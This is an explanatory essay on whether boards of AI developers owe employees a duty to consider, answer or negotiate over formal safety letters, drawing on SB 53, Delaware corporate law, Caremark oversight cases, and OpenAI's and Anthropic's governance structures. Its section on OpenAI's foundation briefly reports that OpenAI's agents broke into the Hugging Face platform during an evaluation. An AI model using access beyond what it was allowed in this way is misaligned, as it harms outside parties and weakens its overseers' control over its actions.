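# Do company boards owe employees a duty to respond to formal AI safety concerns?

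## Boards, formal safety concerns, and three possible duties

A board of directors holds final authority over a company and supervises its executives. Employees who think their company is about to do something dangerous sometimes write to the board, in some cases after raising the matter with their managers without result. At companies that train the most capable AI models, these letters concern dangers that extend well beyond the workplace, such as a model that helps strangers break into computer networks or one that its developers cannot reliably control. Directors who receive such a letter must decide whether to read it, investigate it, reply to it, and meet the people who sent it. How much of that they owe the sender depends on company law, whistleblower statutes, labour law and the company's own promises. Legislators and judges wrote most of that law with other industries in mind.

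In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, disagreed over whether work on the most advanced models should continue. Some researchers wanted a pause in training, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. IBTimes UK reported in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* that OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic by pointing to its readiness to hold back even to its own disadvantage. Both companies were responding to Axios rather than to the employees.

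### What a board does

Shareholders usually elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, set top executives' pay, approve the largest decisions and, if necessary, dismiss the people they appointed. Most directors serve part-time. They meet a few times a year, rely largely on papers prepared by executives, and act by vote, so a single sympathetic director cannot order anything. Executives run the company. They hire staff, sign contracts, schedule training runs and decide when a model goes on sale, except where the board has reserved a decision for itself. The chief executive commonly sits on the board too, which makes the two groups less distinct in practice, though they remain separate in law.

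This arrangement is why a letter from an employee can matter so much. Directors rely mainly on executives for information. If the executives are keen to release a model that a tester thinks is unsafe, the directors may hear a softened version of the tester's view, or not hear it at all. A letter addressed to the board bypasses the executives and goes to the last people inside the company who can overrule the chief executive.

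Boards delegate some of their work to committees of directors, so a letter to the right committee is in practice a letter to the board. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni used *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to write to the company's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, and to two other bodies, because all of them "hold oversight responsibility for safety". Some advisory councils and staff panels also have influence, but a concern sent only to them may never reach the directors unless their members can decide something or must pass the letter on to people who can.

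### What makes a concern formal

A formal safety concern is a written, identifiable report of a danger, sent through a set channel or addressed to people with authority to act on it. Writing records the date and content, so nobody can later dispute what the directors were given. A report is identifiable if a reader can tell that it describes a danger and which one, including the model, the test and the harm the writer expects. An anonymous report can be as formal as a signed one, though a company that wants to reply needs a way to reach the writer without knowing their name. California's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models), requires the large ones to run an internal channel that certain employees can use anonymously.

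Much of what AI employees have said about danger falls outside this definition. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned in September 2026, staff at several companies traded views in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Some urged top executives to pause. A conversation at dinner leaves no record, and the record of a group chat goes to colleagues who have no power over a release date. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The warning was very grave, but he addressed it to the public and did not tie it to a particular decision that a board could make or reverse.

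A board has nothing to answer when employees address a written, public and definite request to someone else. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to manage the pace of AI development. Conversations with directors are harder cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said that OpenAI employees took worries about lax security to the company's leaders and its board. A spoken warning of that kind can make a director aware of a problem, but it is a poor basis for a duty to reply because the two sides can later disagree about what the employee asked and when.

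### Danger to the public and danger to the workers

Suppose an AI company runs a small biology laboratory to check its models' output about pathogens. If a ventilation hood there is faulty, it endangers the staff. American workplace safety law requires employers to protect their employees from recognised serious hazards, and labour law protects two or more employees who complain about the hood together. If the hood works but a model gives strangers usable instructions for growing one of those pathogens, the staff face only the risk that everyone faces, and most workplace safety law does not help them.

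Other statutes, with different tests, cover that second danger. Under California's SB 53, an employee may use the internal channel if she honestly believes that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act itself. This wording excludes ordinary workplace hazards and vague unease about the technology.

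*AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether employees could argue that a catastrophe for everyone is also bad for working conditions. It suggests that this probably would not work, on the grounds that a generally destructive event counts only if it would damage working conditions more than everything else. The essay is commentary and cites no decision for this, but the reasoning fits the purpose of labour law, which deals with the bargain between an employer and its staff. The essay also notes that many safety questions are workplace questions too, such as the staffing of safety teams or protection for whistleblowers. The way employees phrase a letter can therefore change which law applies to it. The complaint "This model is unsafe to release" concerns the public, while "Our team had four days for a three-week test" also concerns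 the team's own work.

### An example

To illustrate how the duties differ, suppose a researcher in California works for a frontier developer. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit. It is large enough that SB 53 requires it to write and publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, according to the summary in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Under the company's framework, a model that gives more than a threshold amount of help with attacks on critical infrastructure may not be released without stronger safeguards. The researcher tests a model that is due for release and finds that it exceeds the threshold.

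She writes to the board, attaching the results, and forty colleagues co-sign the letter. They ask for a delay to the release and a written reply within 30 days. A group of the company's users, none of them employees, sends the board the same complaint.

The senders agree about the facts but differ in their legal position. The researcher's job makes her a "covered employee" under SB 53. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains the term as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the relevant risks, in her case the risk of critical safety incidents. Some of the forty do similar work, but others write billing software and probably do not meet the definition. The users plainly do not meet it. The two requests also differ, because a delay is a decision about the product, while a reply concerns how the board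 treats the people who wrote to it. None of the duties described next would guarantee the delay.

### To consider, to answer, to negotiate

The duty to consider requires directors to take in a concern and weigh it in good faith, but not to reply. They breach it if they leave the letter unopened, let an assistant file it, or glance at it with their minds already made up. Directors who read the test results and think about them can still approve the release without breaching the duty, even if a better board would have decided otherwise. A committee can read the letter for them and an executive can summarise it, though a summary by the executive whom the letter criticises is weak evidence that anyone weighed the employee's side.

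This duty is flawed from the sender's point of view because she cannot see whether the board has performed it. If she hears nothing, the directors may have discussed her letter for two hours or thrown it away. Proving a breach requires the minutes, the directors' papers, or a witness who was at the meeting. Showing that the letter was delivered is not enough. SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from the internal channel, and the responses to them, with officers and directors at least once each quarter, except with an officer or director whom the report accuses. Sharing a report does not ensure that the directors consider it, and a quarterly report could come too late if the model ships next month.

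Investigating a concern is a step between considering it and answering it. Directors can consider a letter by weighing what it contains, but investigating means gathering facts that it lacks, by rerunning the test, interviewing the team or hiring an outside expert. Good-faith consideration sometimes leads straight to an investigation because the directors cannot judge the claim without more facts. An investigation may be unnecessary, for example, if they already have the full test data or if the letter is based on a plain misreading of the framework. A company can also investigate thoroughly without telling the person who raised the concern that it did so.

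The duty to answer is a duty to tell the person who raised a concern what the company did about it and, in stronger forms, why. It has four grades, which differ so much that a promise "to respond" means little unless the grade is clear.

- An acknowledgement confirms that the letter arrived. The company breaches this duty only by failing to send one in time.
- A progress report tells the sender where matters stand while the company is still working on them. SB 53 contains a duty of this grade: the California Legislature prescribed a monthly update to the person who made the disclosure, on the status of the investigation and the actions taken in response. Silence in a month when an update is due is a breach, and so, presumably, is an update with no information about either subject.
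- An outcome tells the sender what the company decided. "The release will go ahead on the 14th" is enough. "Your concern remains important to us" is not.
- Reasons tell the sender why, and they have to meet the point she raised. In the example, "the board is satisfied that the model is safe" merely restates the outcome. A reasoned answer would deal with the failed threshold: the test was faulty, or engineers have added the stronger safeguards, or the board has decided to depart from the framework and accepts the risk.

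Who answers, and to whom, also matters. The day after the three dismissed OpenAI researchers published their letter, the company posted a reply on X, which CBS News quoted in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In the post, the company attributed the dismissals to a breach of policies on sensitive information and agreed with the letter on one technical point. The content of that answer is fairly full, but the researchers had written to bodies that oversee safety, and a company's public post does not show that the members of those bodies formed their own view.

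The duty to negotiate requires directors, or the managers who act for them, to meet and bargain in good faith, but not to agree. They breach it by refusing to meet, by sending someone who has no authority to settle anything, or by holding talks while determined to concede nothing. They do not breach it by keeping their position after real talks. In the example, the forty-one signatories might propose an eight-week delay, the company might offer two weeks with an outside test, and the talks might fail. If both sides were trying to reach agreement, the company has met this duty even though the model ships on time.

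Minnesota's labour law for public employees has distinguished meeting from negotiating since the 1970s, and the U.S. Supreme Court described the scheme in Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight (1984). Over pay, hours and personnel policies that affect working conditions, a public employer had to "meet and negotiate" with the employees' representative, and both sides had to seek an agreement in good faith. On other matters related to the job, professional employees such as college teachers had a right to "meet and confer", but the statute did not require either side to try to agree. The legislature reasoned that professionals' knowledge and expertise could help an employer make policy. The colleges used these sessions to discuss curriculum, accreditation and budgets, which remained the administration's decisions. A researcher who wants to present her test results to the directors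 in person, and would accept their decision, is asking for something much closer to conferring than to bargaining.

The table applies the tests to the letter from the example. It also brings out that a board can answer without having considered.

| What the board does within the 30 days | Considered? | Answered? | Negotiated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the letter unread and sends nothing | No | No | No |
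| Sends an automatic receipt and files the letter unread | No | Acknowledgement only | No |
| Studies the results, questions the head of testing, approves the release, sends nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Orders a second test, finds the model safe, sends nothing | Yes, and investigated | No | No |
| Studies the results and writes that the release will go ahead | Yes | Outcome, no reasons | No |
| Studies the results and explains in writing why the failed test did not change its mind | Yes | Outcome and reasons | No |
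| Meets the signatories, offers a shorter delay and explains why it will go no further; the talks fail | Yes | Yes, in person, though not in writing | Yes |

### Two rules from public law

Under American constitutional law, a right to raise a concern does not include a right to a response, even from the government.

The leading case began when Arkansas's highway department discharged one worker and suspended another, and both asked their union to take up their grievances. According to the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Arkansas State Highway Emp. Local 1315 v. Smith* (1978), the union forwarded each worker's letter with its own letter requesting a meeting, but the employer's representative did not respond. The State Highway Commission would consider a grievance only if the employee submitted it directly. Two lower courts found that this rule violated the First Amendment, which protects speech,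 association and the right to petition the government.

In Smith v. Arkansas State Highway Employees (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The First Amendment protected the workers from retaliation for speaking, joining a union and petitioning openly, but the Court wrote that it did not impose "any affirmative obligation on the government to listen, to respond" or, in that setting, to recognise the union and bargain with it (quoted in Vile, 2009, *Smith v. Arkansas State Highway Employees*). Those obligations are close to the three duties defined above, and the Court rejected all of them. The justices wrote that all the commission had done was "simply to ignore the union", which it was free to do.

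The facts were milder than that language. The commission did accept complaints that employees filed personally, and the union could represent its members at the meetings that followed. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, partly because the Court had decided a serious constitutional question without a full hearing. But five years later, in Knight, the Court addressed the question in a full opinion and reached the same conclusion. Twenty college instructors who did not belong to the faculty union wanted to take part in the "meet and confer" sessions. The majority found that members of the public, public employees and teachers have no constitutional right to make policymakers listen. It reasoned in part that government makes so many decisions affecting so many people that it would likely grind to a halt if the Constitution determined whose voices it must hear. That concern has some force for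 a company with millions of users, but much less for a single letter from forty-one employees about one model.

Federal agencies, by contrast, must respond to significant public comments when they make rules that have the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written views from interested people, and includes a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose when it issues the final version. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the agency "must consider and respond to significant comments", a point already settled by the earlier judgments it cited. The dispute in *Perez* was whether the Department of Labor could change its reading of an overtime regulation without inviting comments. The Court held that it could, because the act exempts rules that merely interpret existing ones from the comment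 process. An agency therefore doesn't owe people a response when it issues an interpretive rule, however strongly they feel about it.

In rulemaking, an agency must consider more comments than it must answer. It must review every comment, regardless of who sends it or in what form, but it has to respond only to the significant ones, which it does when it announces the final rule, according to a guide from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. The National Law Review, a legal news site, quotes a 1973 appeals court as saying that a comment must meet "a threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency's failure to respond becomes a concern. The agency can answer an objection once, in public, for everyone who raised it, and commenters have no right to a private reply.

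All of this is less precise than it sounds. *Responding to Alternatives*, a Michigan Law Review article on an agency's duty to address other options put to it, finds that courts have decided many cases but done little to settle which alternatives need a response or what counts as one. A similar duty for company boards would have both problems. The researcher's letter is an easy case because it gives a test, a threshold and a result. A two-line message that AI is moving too fast would probably not require a response, and most real letters will fall somewhere between the two.

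Neither rule binds a private company. The First Amendment restrains government, so a developer's board cannot violate it by ignoring a letter. The Administrative Procedure Act governs federal agencies, so it does not require a developer to publish a proposed release and reply to comments on it. Still, the two rules show that freedom to speak does not by itself create a duty to answer, but a statute can. They also show that such a duty is workable for bodies that receive far more mail than any board, provided the duty has a threshold. The Court in Smith also remarked that a private employer who bypassed a union in the same way might well commit an unfair labour practice. In this respect, labour statutes can give a company's employees a stronger claim to a hearing than the highway workers had.

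### Duties about employees and duties owed to them

A landlord promises the bank that holds the mortgage to keep a block of flats insured. The promise concerns the tenants' homes and benefits them, but the landlord owes the duty to the bank. If the landlord lets the policy lapse, the tenants ordinarily cannot complain, though the bank can.

The same distinction applies to everything directors might have to do with a safety concern. A duty is *owed to* a person if that person can complain of its breach in their own right. The law may require directors to take warnings from staff seriously, but make that duty owed only to the company. An employee whose warning was ignored could not then complain of the breach in her own right, though she might give evidence in someone else's lawsuit. Or a statute may require a company to reply to her but leave enforcement to a public official, so that she cannot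 enforce the requirement herself. A company may also promise answers in a policy that nobody can enforce.

Any supposed duty to respond therefore raises two separate questions: what the directors must do, and who can hold them to it. In the example, if the 30 days pass without a reply, the researcher, the colleague who writes billing software and the users' group will all have sent the board the same facts and been treated the same way. Whether a court or an agency would hear a complaint from any of them depends on who they are and which law or promise they can cite, and the directors may well have wronged one of them and not the others.

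## Whom directors owe their duties to

The company in the example is a Delaware corporation, as are many of the largest American companies, wherever their offices are. Delaware directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, but not to its employees. These are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. If the directors throw the researcher's letter away, they may be careless or even disloyal, but she cannot sue them for it as an employee because they do not owe her these duties.

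Under the ordinary rule stated by Delaware judges, directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and may consider other groups "only instrumentally to advance that end" (quoted in Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A board can therefore take the researcher's letter very seriously, because if the model helped someone black out a city, the company would also face lawsuits, regulatory action and a collapse in its value. If the harm would fall on strangers and cost the company nothing, the rule gives directors much less reason to act, although they still may not knowingly have the company break the law.

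In North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors cannot bring direct claims against directors for breach of fiduciary duty, even when the company is insolvent. The court reasoned that contracts and other bodies of law already protect creditors. A court could reject employees' claims for the same reason, pointing to their employment contracts, labour law and the whistleblower statutes.

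Employees can have great power over a board without any right to sue it. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, recount how nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees wrote to its board in November 2023, three days after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Two days later, Altman was back and most of the board had left. The threat worked because the company could not function without its staff. Forty-one signatories who want a release delayed have less leverage and depend more on their legal rights.

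### Business judgment and the interests of employees

Shareholders can sue, but they rarely win if the directors made the decision honestly. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. Directors who study the failed test and approve the release anyway are therefore fairly unlikely to lose a shareholder suit, even if the release goes badly.

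The Delaware Supreme Court enforced the requirement to be informed in Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), finding directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk and without seeing the documents. A board that approves a release without opening a letter about a failed safety test is open to the same criticism. But gross negligence is hard to prove, and the year after Van Gorkom, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to adopt charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for carelessness. Such provisions are now common. The business judgment rule protects decisions, so if the directors never made one, a shareholder's complaint usually falls under the duty of oversight instead.

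More than thirty states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which permit directors to consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders. Many date from the takeover battles of the 1980s, when boards wanted a lawful reason to refuse a high bid from a buyer who planned to close factories. The statutes rarely require directors to consider these groups. New York's permits directors to consider current and retired employees but expressly creates no duty to anyone to do so. Connecticut once required some boards to consider employees, but its legislature changed "shall" to "may" in 2010. A board in one of these states that delays a profitable model out of concern for its staff or the public can cite the statute if a shareholder objects, but the statute gives employees no claim if the board ignores that concern.

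### The shareholder's demand

Corporate law does require directors to deal with one kind of formal complaint, a shareholder's demand that the board act on a wrong done to the company. A shareholder who believes that someone has wronged the company, often the directors themselves, can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Because the claim belongs to the company, the board normally decides whether to pursue it, so the shareholder must first demand that the board act or explain to the court why a demand would be futile. A proper demand identifies the alleged wrongdoers, describes what they did and how it harmed the company, and states the remedy the shareholder wants.

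In Rales v. Blasband (1993), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors must decide how best to inform themselves of the facts and the legal and financial considerations. If they need an investigation, they must conduct it reasonably and in good faith. They then weigh their options, including a lawsuit and an internal correction.

The board must consider a shareholder's demand and investigate where the facts call for it. It also has a limited duty to answer. In Grimes v. Donald (1996), the court said that a company may not stay neutral when it receives a demand, so the board has to take a position. It need not give full reasons, but a shareholder who gets only a curt refusal can use her statutory right to inspect company records to look for the basis of the decision.

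Overturning a refusal is difficult. Courts apply the business judgment rule, so the shareholder must allege specific facts that cast reasonable doubt on the board's good faith, independence or care, before she can use the lawsuit to obtain the company's files. Under Spiegel v. Buntrock (1990), a shareholder who makes a demand also gives up the argument that the board was too compromised to consider it. Many plaintiffs therefore skip the demand and argue that it would have been futile because at least half of the directors profited from the wrong, face a serious risk of liability for it, or depend on someone who does. The Model Business Corporation Act, on which many other states base their law, requires a demand in every case. The shareholder must then wait 90 days before suing, unless the board refuses sooner or the delay would cause irreparable injury.

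The researcher's letter would not qualify as a demand, because she did not write as a shareholder and the company could hardly sue anyone over a release that has not happened yet. If the directors knowingly approved a release that broke the law and the company paid a penalty, a shareholder could make a demand based on the same facts, but the model would already be on sale.

### What the public benefit form changes

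The company in the example is a public benefit corporation, as are Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the balancing duty that defines this form, and each company names its public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The duty looks promising for the researcher because employees are surely among those whose interests the board must weigh, and her letter reports a danger to the public, which the company exists partly to benefit.

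Section 365(b), however, provides that the public benefit provisions do not give directors "any duty to any person" because of that person's interest in the public benefit or an interest that the company's conduct affects. The board must still balance interests, but it does not owe that duty to the researcher, her colleagues or the users. Because the section excludes only duties arising from the public benefit provisions, it does not affect what the company owes the researcher under SB 53, labour law or a contract.

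Shareholders do not get much from the balancing duty either. Under section 365(b), a director's balancing decision satisfies her fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera describe this as a statutory business judgment rule. Section 365(c) adds that, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on excusing and indemnifying directors. So where a company has excused its directors from damages for carelessness, a shareholder who proves that they balanced badly can probably get only a court order about the decision itself.

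In July 2026, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, issued its first written decision applying these provisions to a change of control. In Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management, MPower Financing, a lender and public benefit corporation, had run short of cash. It accepted financing that let two of its existing lenders raise their joint holding of its common stock from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the highest value for shareholders, as directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must when they sell control. The court dismissed the claims, holding that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation.

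The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads the decision as confirming that such directors "can and must balance" the competing interests. The decision supports "can" more firmly than "must", because the plaintiffs in Drakes Landing wanted a better deal for shareholders and did not challenge how the directors had weighed anyone else's interests. It therefore helps a board that gives up some profit for public safety, but the court did not have to decide what happens to a board that never considers public safety. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. A careful board that follows this advice would want the researcher's letter among its papers, but it would not need to reply to her.

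Section 366 of the statute requires the company to send shareholders a statement at least every two years on its public benefit objectives, how it measures them and how far it has met them. The company does not have to show this statement to employees without shares unless its certificate or bylaws require publication. A general statement every two years would also be a poor response to a letter raising safety concerns about a release due the next month.

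Under section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing only if they own at least 2 per cent of the company's outstanding shares between them. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a large AI developer, $2 million is far less than 2 per cent of the shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, values the OpenAI nonprofit foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. That stake is only part of the company, so 2 per cent of the whole must be worth at least roughly $4 billion.

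Many AI researchers take part of their pay in equity, and those who own shares have the same rights as any other shareholder. Unexercised options and unvested stock units do not give an employee these rights, because she does not own the shares yet. Once she does, she can make a demand, ask to inspect records and bring a derivative suit, provided that she owned the shares when the wrong took place. At a listed company she may also be able to put a shareholder proposal to a vote. The forty-one signatories would need about $49,000 of stock each to meet the $2 million threshold together, which well-paid engineers might manage. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported in June that OpenAI had filed for a public offering, so a listing could make such a suit feasible for its staff. They would still be suing over what the directors owed the company and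 its shareholders, and the board's failure to reply to employees would be evidence at most.

### The British duty to "have regard"

British directors must consider employees' interests, which New York law does not require of directors. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members (its shareholders). In doing so, they must "have regard" to several matters, including the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of the company's employees, and the effect of its operations on the community and the environment.

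Employees still cannot enforce this duty, because section 170 of the same act says directors owe it to the company. The company can sue, or a shareholder can sue on its behalf with the court's permission, which is hard to get. In 2023 the environmental group ClientEarth, which held 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The judge refused. He thought the directors should decide how much weight to give each consideration, and that the court was poorly placed to do it for them. Large British companies must also publish a yearly statement on how their directors had regard to the listed matters, but it need not address any particular employee's concern.

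*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article on several common-law countries, calls employees' ability to enforce the duty "exceptionally limited" and lawsuits over it extraordinarily rare. It covers companies that adopt AI and replace staff with it, not companies that develop it, but it discusses the same general duty. It also says a court may look past a director's own view of what was best if he completely failed to consider the company's interests, acted in bad faith, or kept material information from the board, for example by concealing problems that an audit found in an AI system. An executive director who hid the researcher's test results from his fellow directors would be in much the same position. He might well have breached his duty, though again he owes that duty to the company and not to her.

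### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for a public benefit corporation. The foundation controls the corporation, which runs the business. This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a restructuring in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and the power to remove them, as long as the foundation keeps a special class of shares.

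The memorandum also limits what the company's directors may consider on safety and security issues. They must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the "pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Taken literally, the last phrase excludes employees' interests too. Directors would then weigh a letter from staff for what it reveals about the danger to humanity, but not for the staff's own stake in the matter.

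It is unclear how this fits with section 365(a), which requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' interests, not disregard them. The undertaking relies on section 141(a) of the same Delaware corporate statute, which allows a certificate of incorporation to vary the board's powers. Section 367 also leaves unclear whether a shareholder suing over the mission-only rule would need to hold 2 per cent of the shares, since that threshold applies to suits that enforce the *balancing* requirement.

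The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The committee's members are about the best people for an employee with a failed test result to write to, since they can stop the release and must disregard the lost revenue. Korbak and colleagues wrote to them too, but the memorandum gives employees no right to a reply from the committee, or even to have it read their letter.

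Different people can enforce different parts of the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Memorandum with California | The state's attorney general, in San Francisco Superior Court |
| Undertakings to Delaware | The state's attorney general |
| The committee's approval right over the company's safety decisions | The foundation, under its contract with the company |
| The mission-only rule in the company's certificate | The foundation, by replacing directors; perhaps other shareholders, by suing |
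| The foundation directors' duties to the mission and the public | Chiefly the attorneys general |

The last row includes the researcher, because the foundation's directors owe duties under the memorandum to its "public beneficiaries", and she is one of them as a human being. But the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An employee can send her letter to that office, though it may not act.

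An employee could reasonably hope that writing to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would help. He opened an investigation in September 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. He then served the company with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The memorandum also entitles his office to meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a foundation committee twice a year. He could raise the employee's letter at those meetings, and would probably get more of an answer than the employee would.

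Observers disagree about how independently the foundation uses its powers. When the restructuring went through, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He reported no pushback. The group still doubts that part-time directors can supervise the company properly, and found no public sign that they have their own staff to help. It also objected that everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter sat on the company's board.

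That last objection is now out of date. On 9 September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. On the company's board, the foundation gave him only a non-voting observer's place. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. An employee who raises a serious concern now has a better chance of reaching a committee member who understands it, but has no stronger legal claim to a response.

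### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no controlling nonprofit. Under section 365, its directors balance shareholders' returns against the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It also has an unusual feature, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors at first and a majority within four years.

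The trustees have power over who sits on the board, but the directors they elect have the same duties as the others and weigh profit along with safety. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must not consider profit when making safety decisions.

Employees have no role in enforcing the trust. As its designers described the agreement in 2023, the company can enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Large enough majorities of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust has the same purpose as the company, and it has no individual beneficiaries who could go to court if the trustees neglected that purpose. An employee whose concerns the directors ignored can write to the trustees, who can replace those directors, but the trustees have no committee like OpenAI's that can halt an upcoming release.

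## The duty of oversight and warnings from employees

The directors in the example owe the researcher no duty as an employee, but they take a legal risk if they knowingly leave her letter unopened. Delaware directors must try to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. This duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after the case that established it, is the closest American corporate law comes to making a board consider an employee's safety concern. Shareholders enforce it through derivative suits, which they usually lose.

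### From Caremark to Blue Bell

Caremark International, a health-care company, paid about $250 million after federal prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders sued the directors, who had not ordered the payments, for allegedly failing to notice them. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement and explained in his opinion when directors are liable for misconduct they did not approve. They must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, because only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would show bad faith. He thought a demanding test also served shareholders, since capable people might refuse to join boards if they could be held personally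 liable for every employee's crime.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions by two men running a fraud. The court said that directors can breach the duty by failing altogether to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag (a warning that reaches them and points to illegality or serious harm). The shareholders' suit against AmSouth's directors failed because the bank had a compliance department that reported to the board, and the shareholders could not identify a red flag that the directors had seen.

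In Stone, the court also treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, not the duty of care, which is why a shareholder must prove bad faith. As the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson points out, the charter provisions that excuse carelessness do not cover disloyalty. A shareholder who proves a breach of the oversight duty can therefore recover money from the directors personally, but she has to show that they knew they were not doing their job. Directors who read the researcher's letter, misunderstand the test and approve the release may have been careless, but they act in bad faith if they tell the company secretary to stop forwarding letters about safety because they would rather not know.

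Few plaintiffs met that standard until Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacterium over several years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations, but the Delaware Supreme Court did not think this was enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. They had no committee for food safety, did not discuss it regularly and did not require managers to report on it. As Meson notes, the claim could proceed even though nobody had shown that the board ignored a specific warning.

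### Boeing's missing route to the board

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software acted on false sensor readings and pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let the main claims proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that she found the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. They alleged that the board had no proper means of overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored red flags between the two crashes.

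Zurn described gaps in the board's oversight similar to those in Marchand. Boeing had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety, the directors did not discuss the subject regularly, and managers had no standing instruction to report on it. She also faulted the board for having no channel through which employees' safety complaints could reach it. Staff had complained to managers about the pressure to produce aircraft quickly, but according to the opinion, none of those complaints reached the directors.

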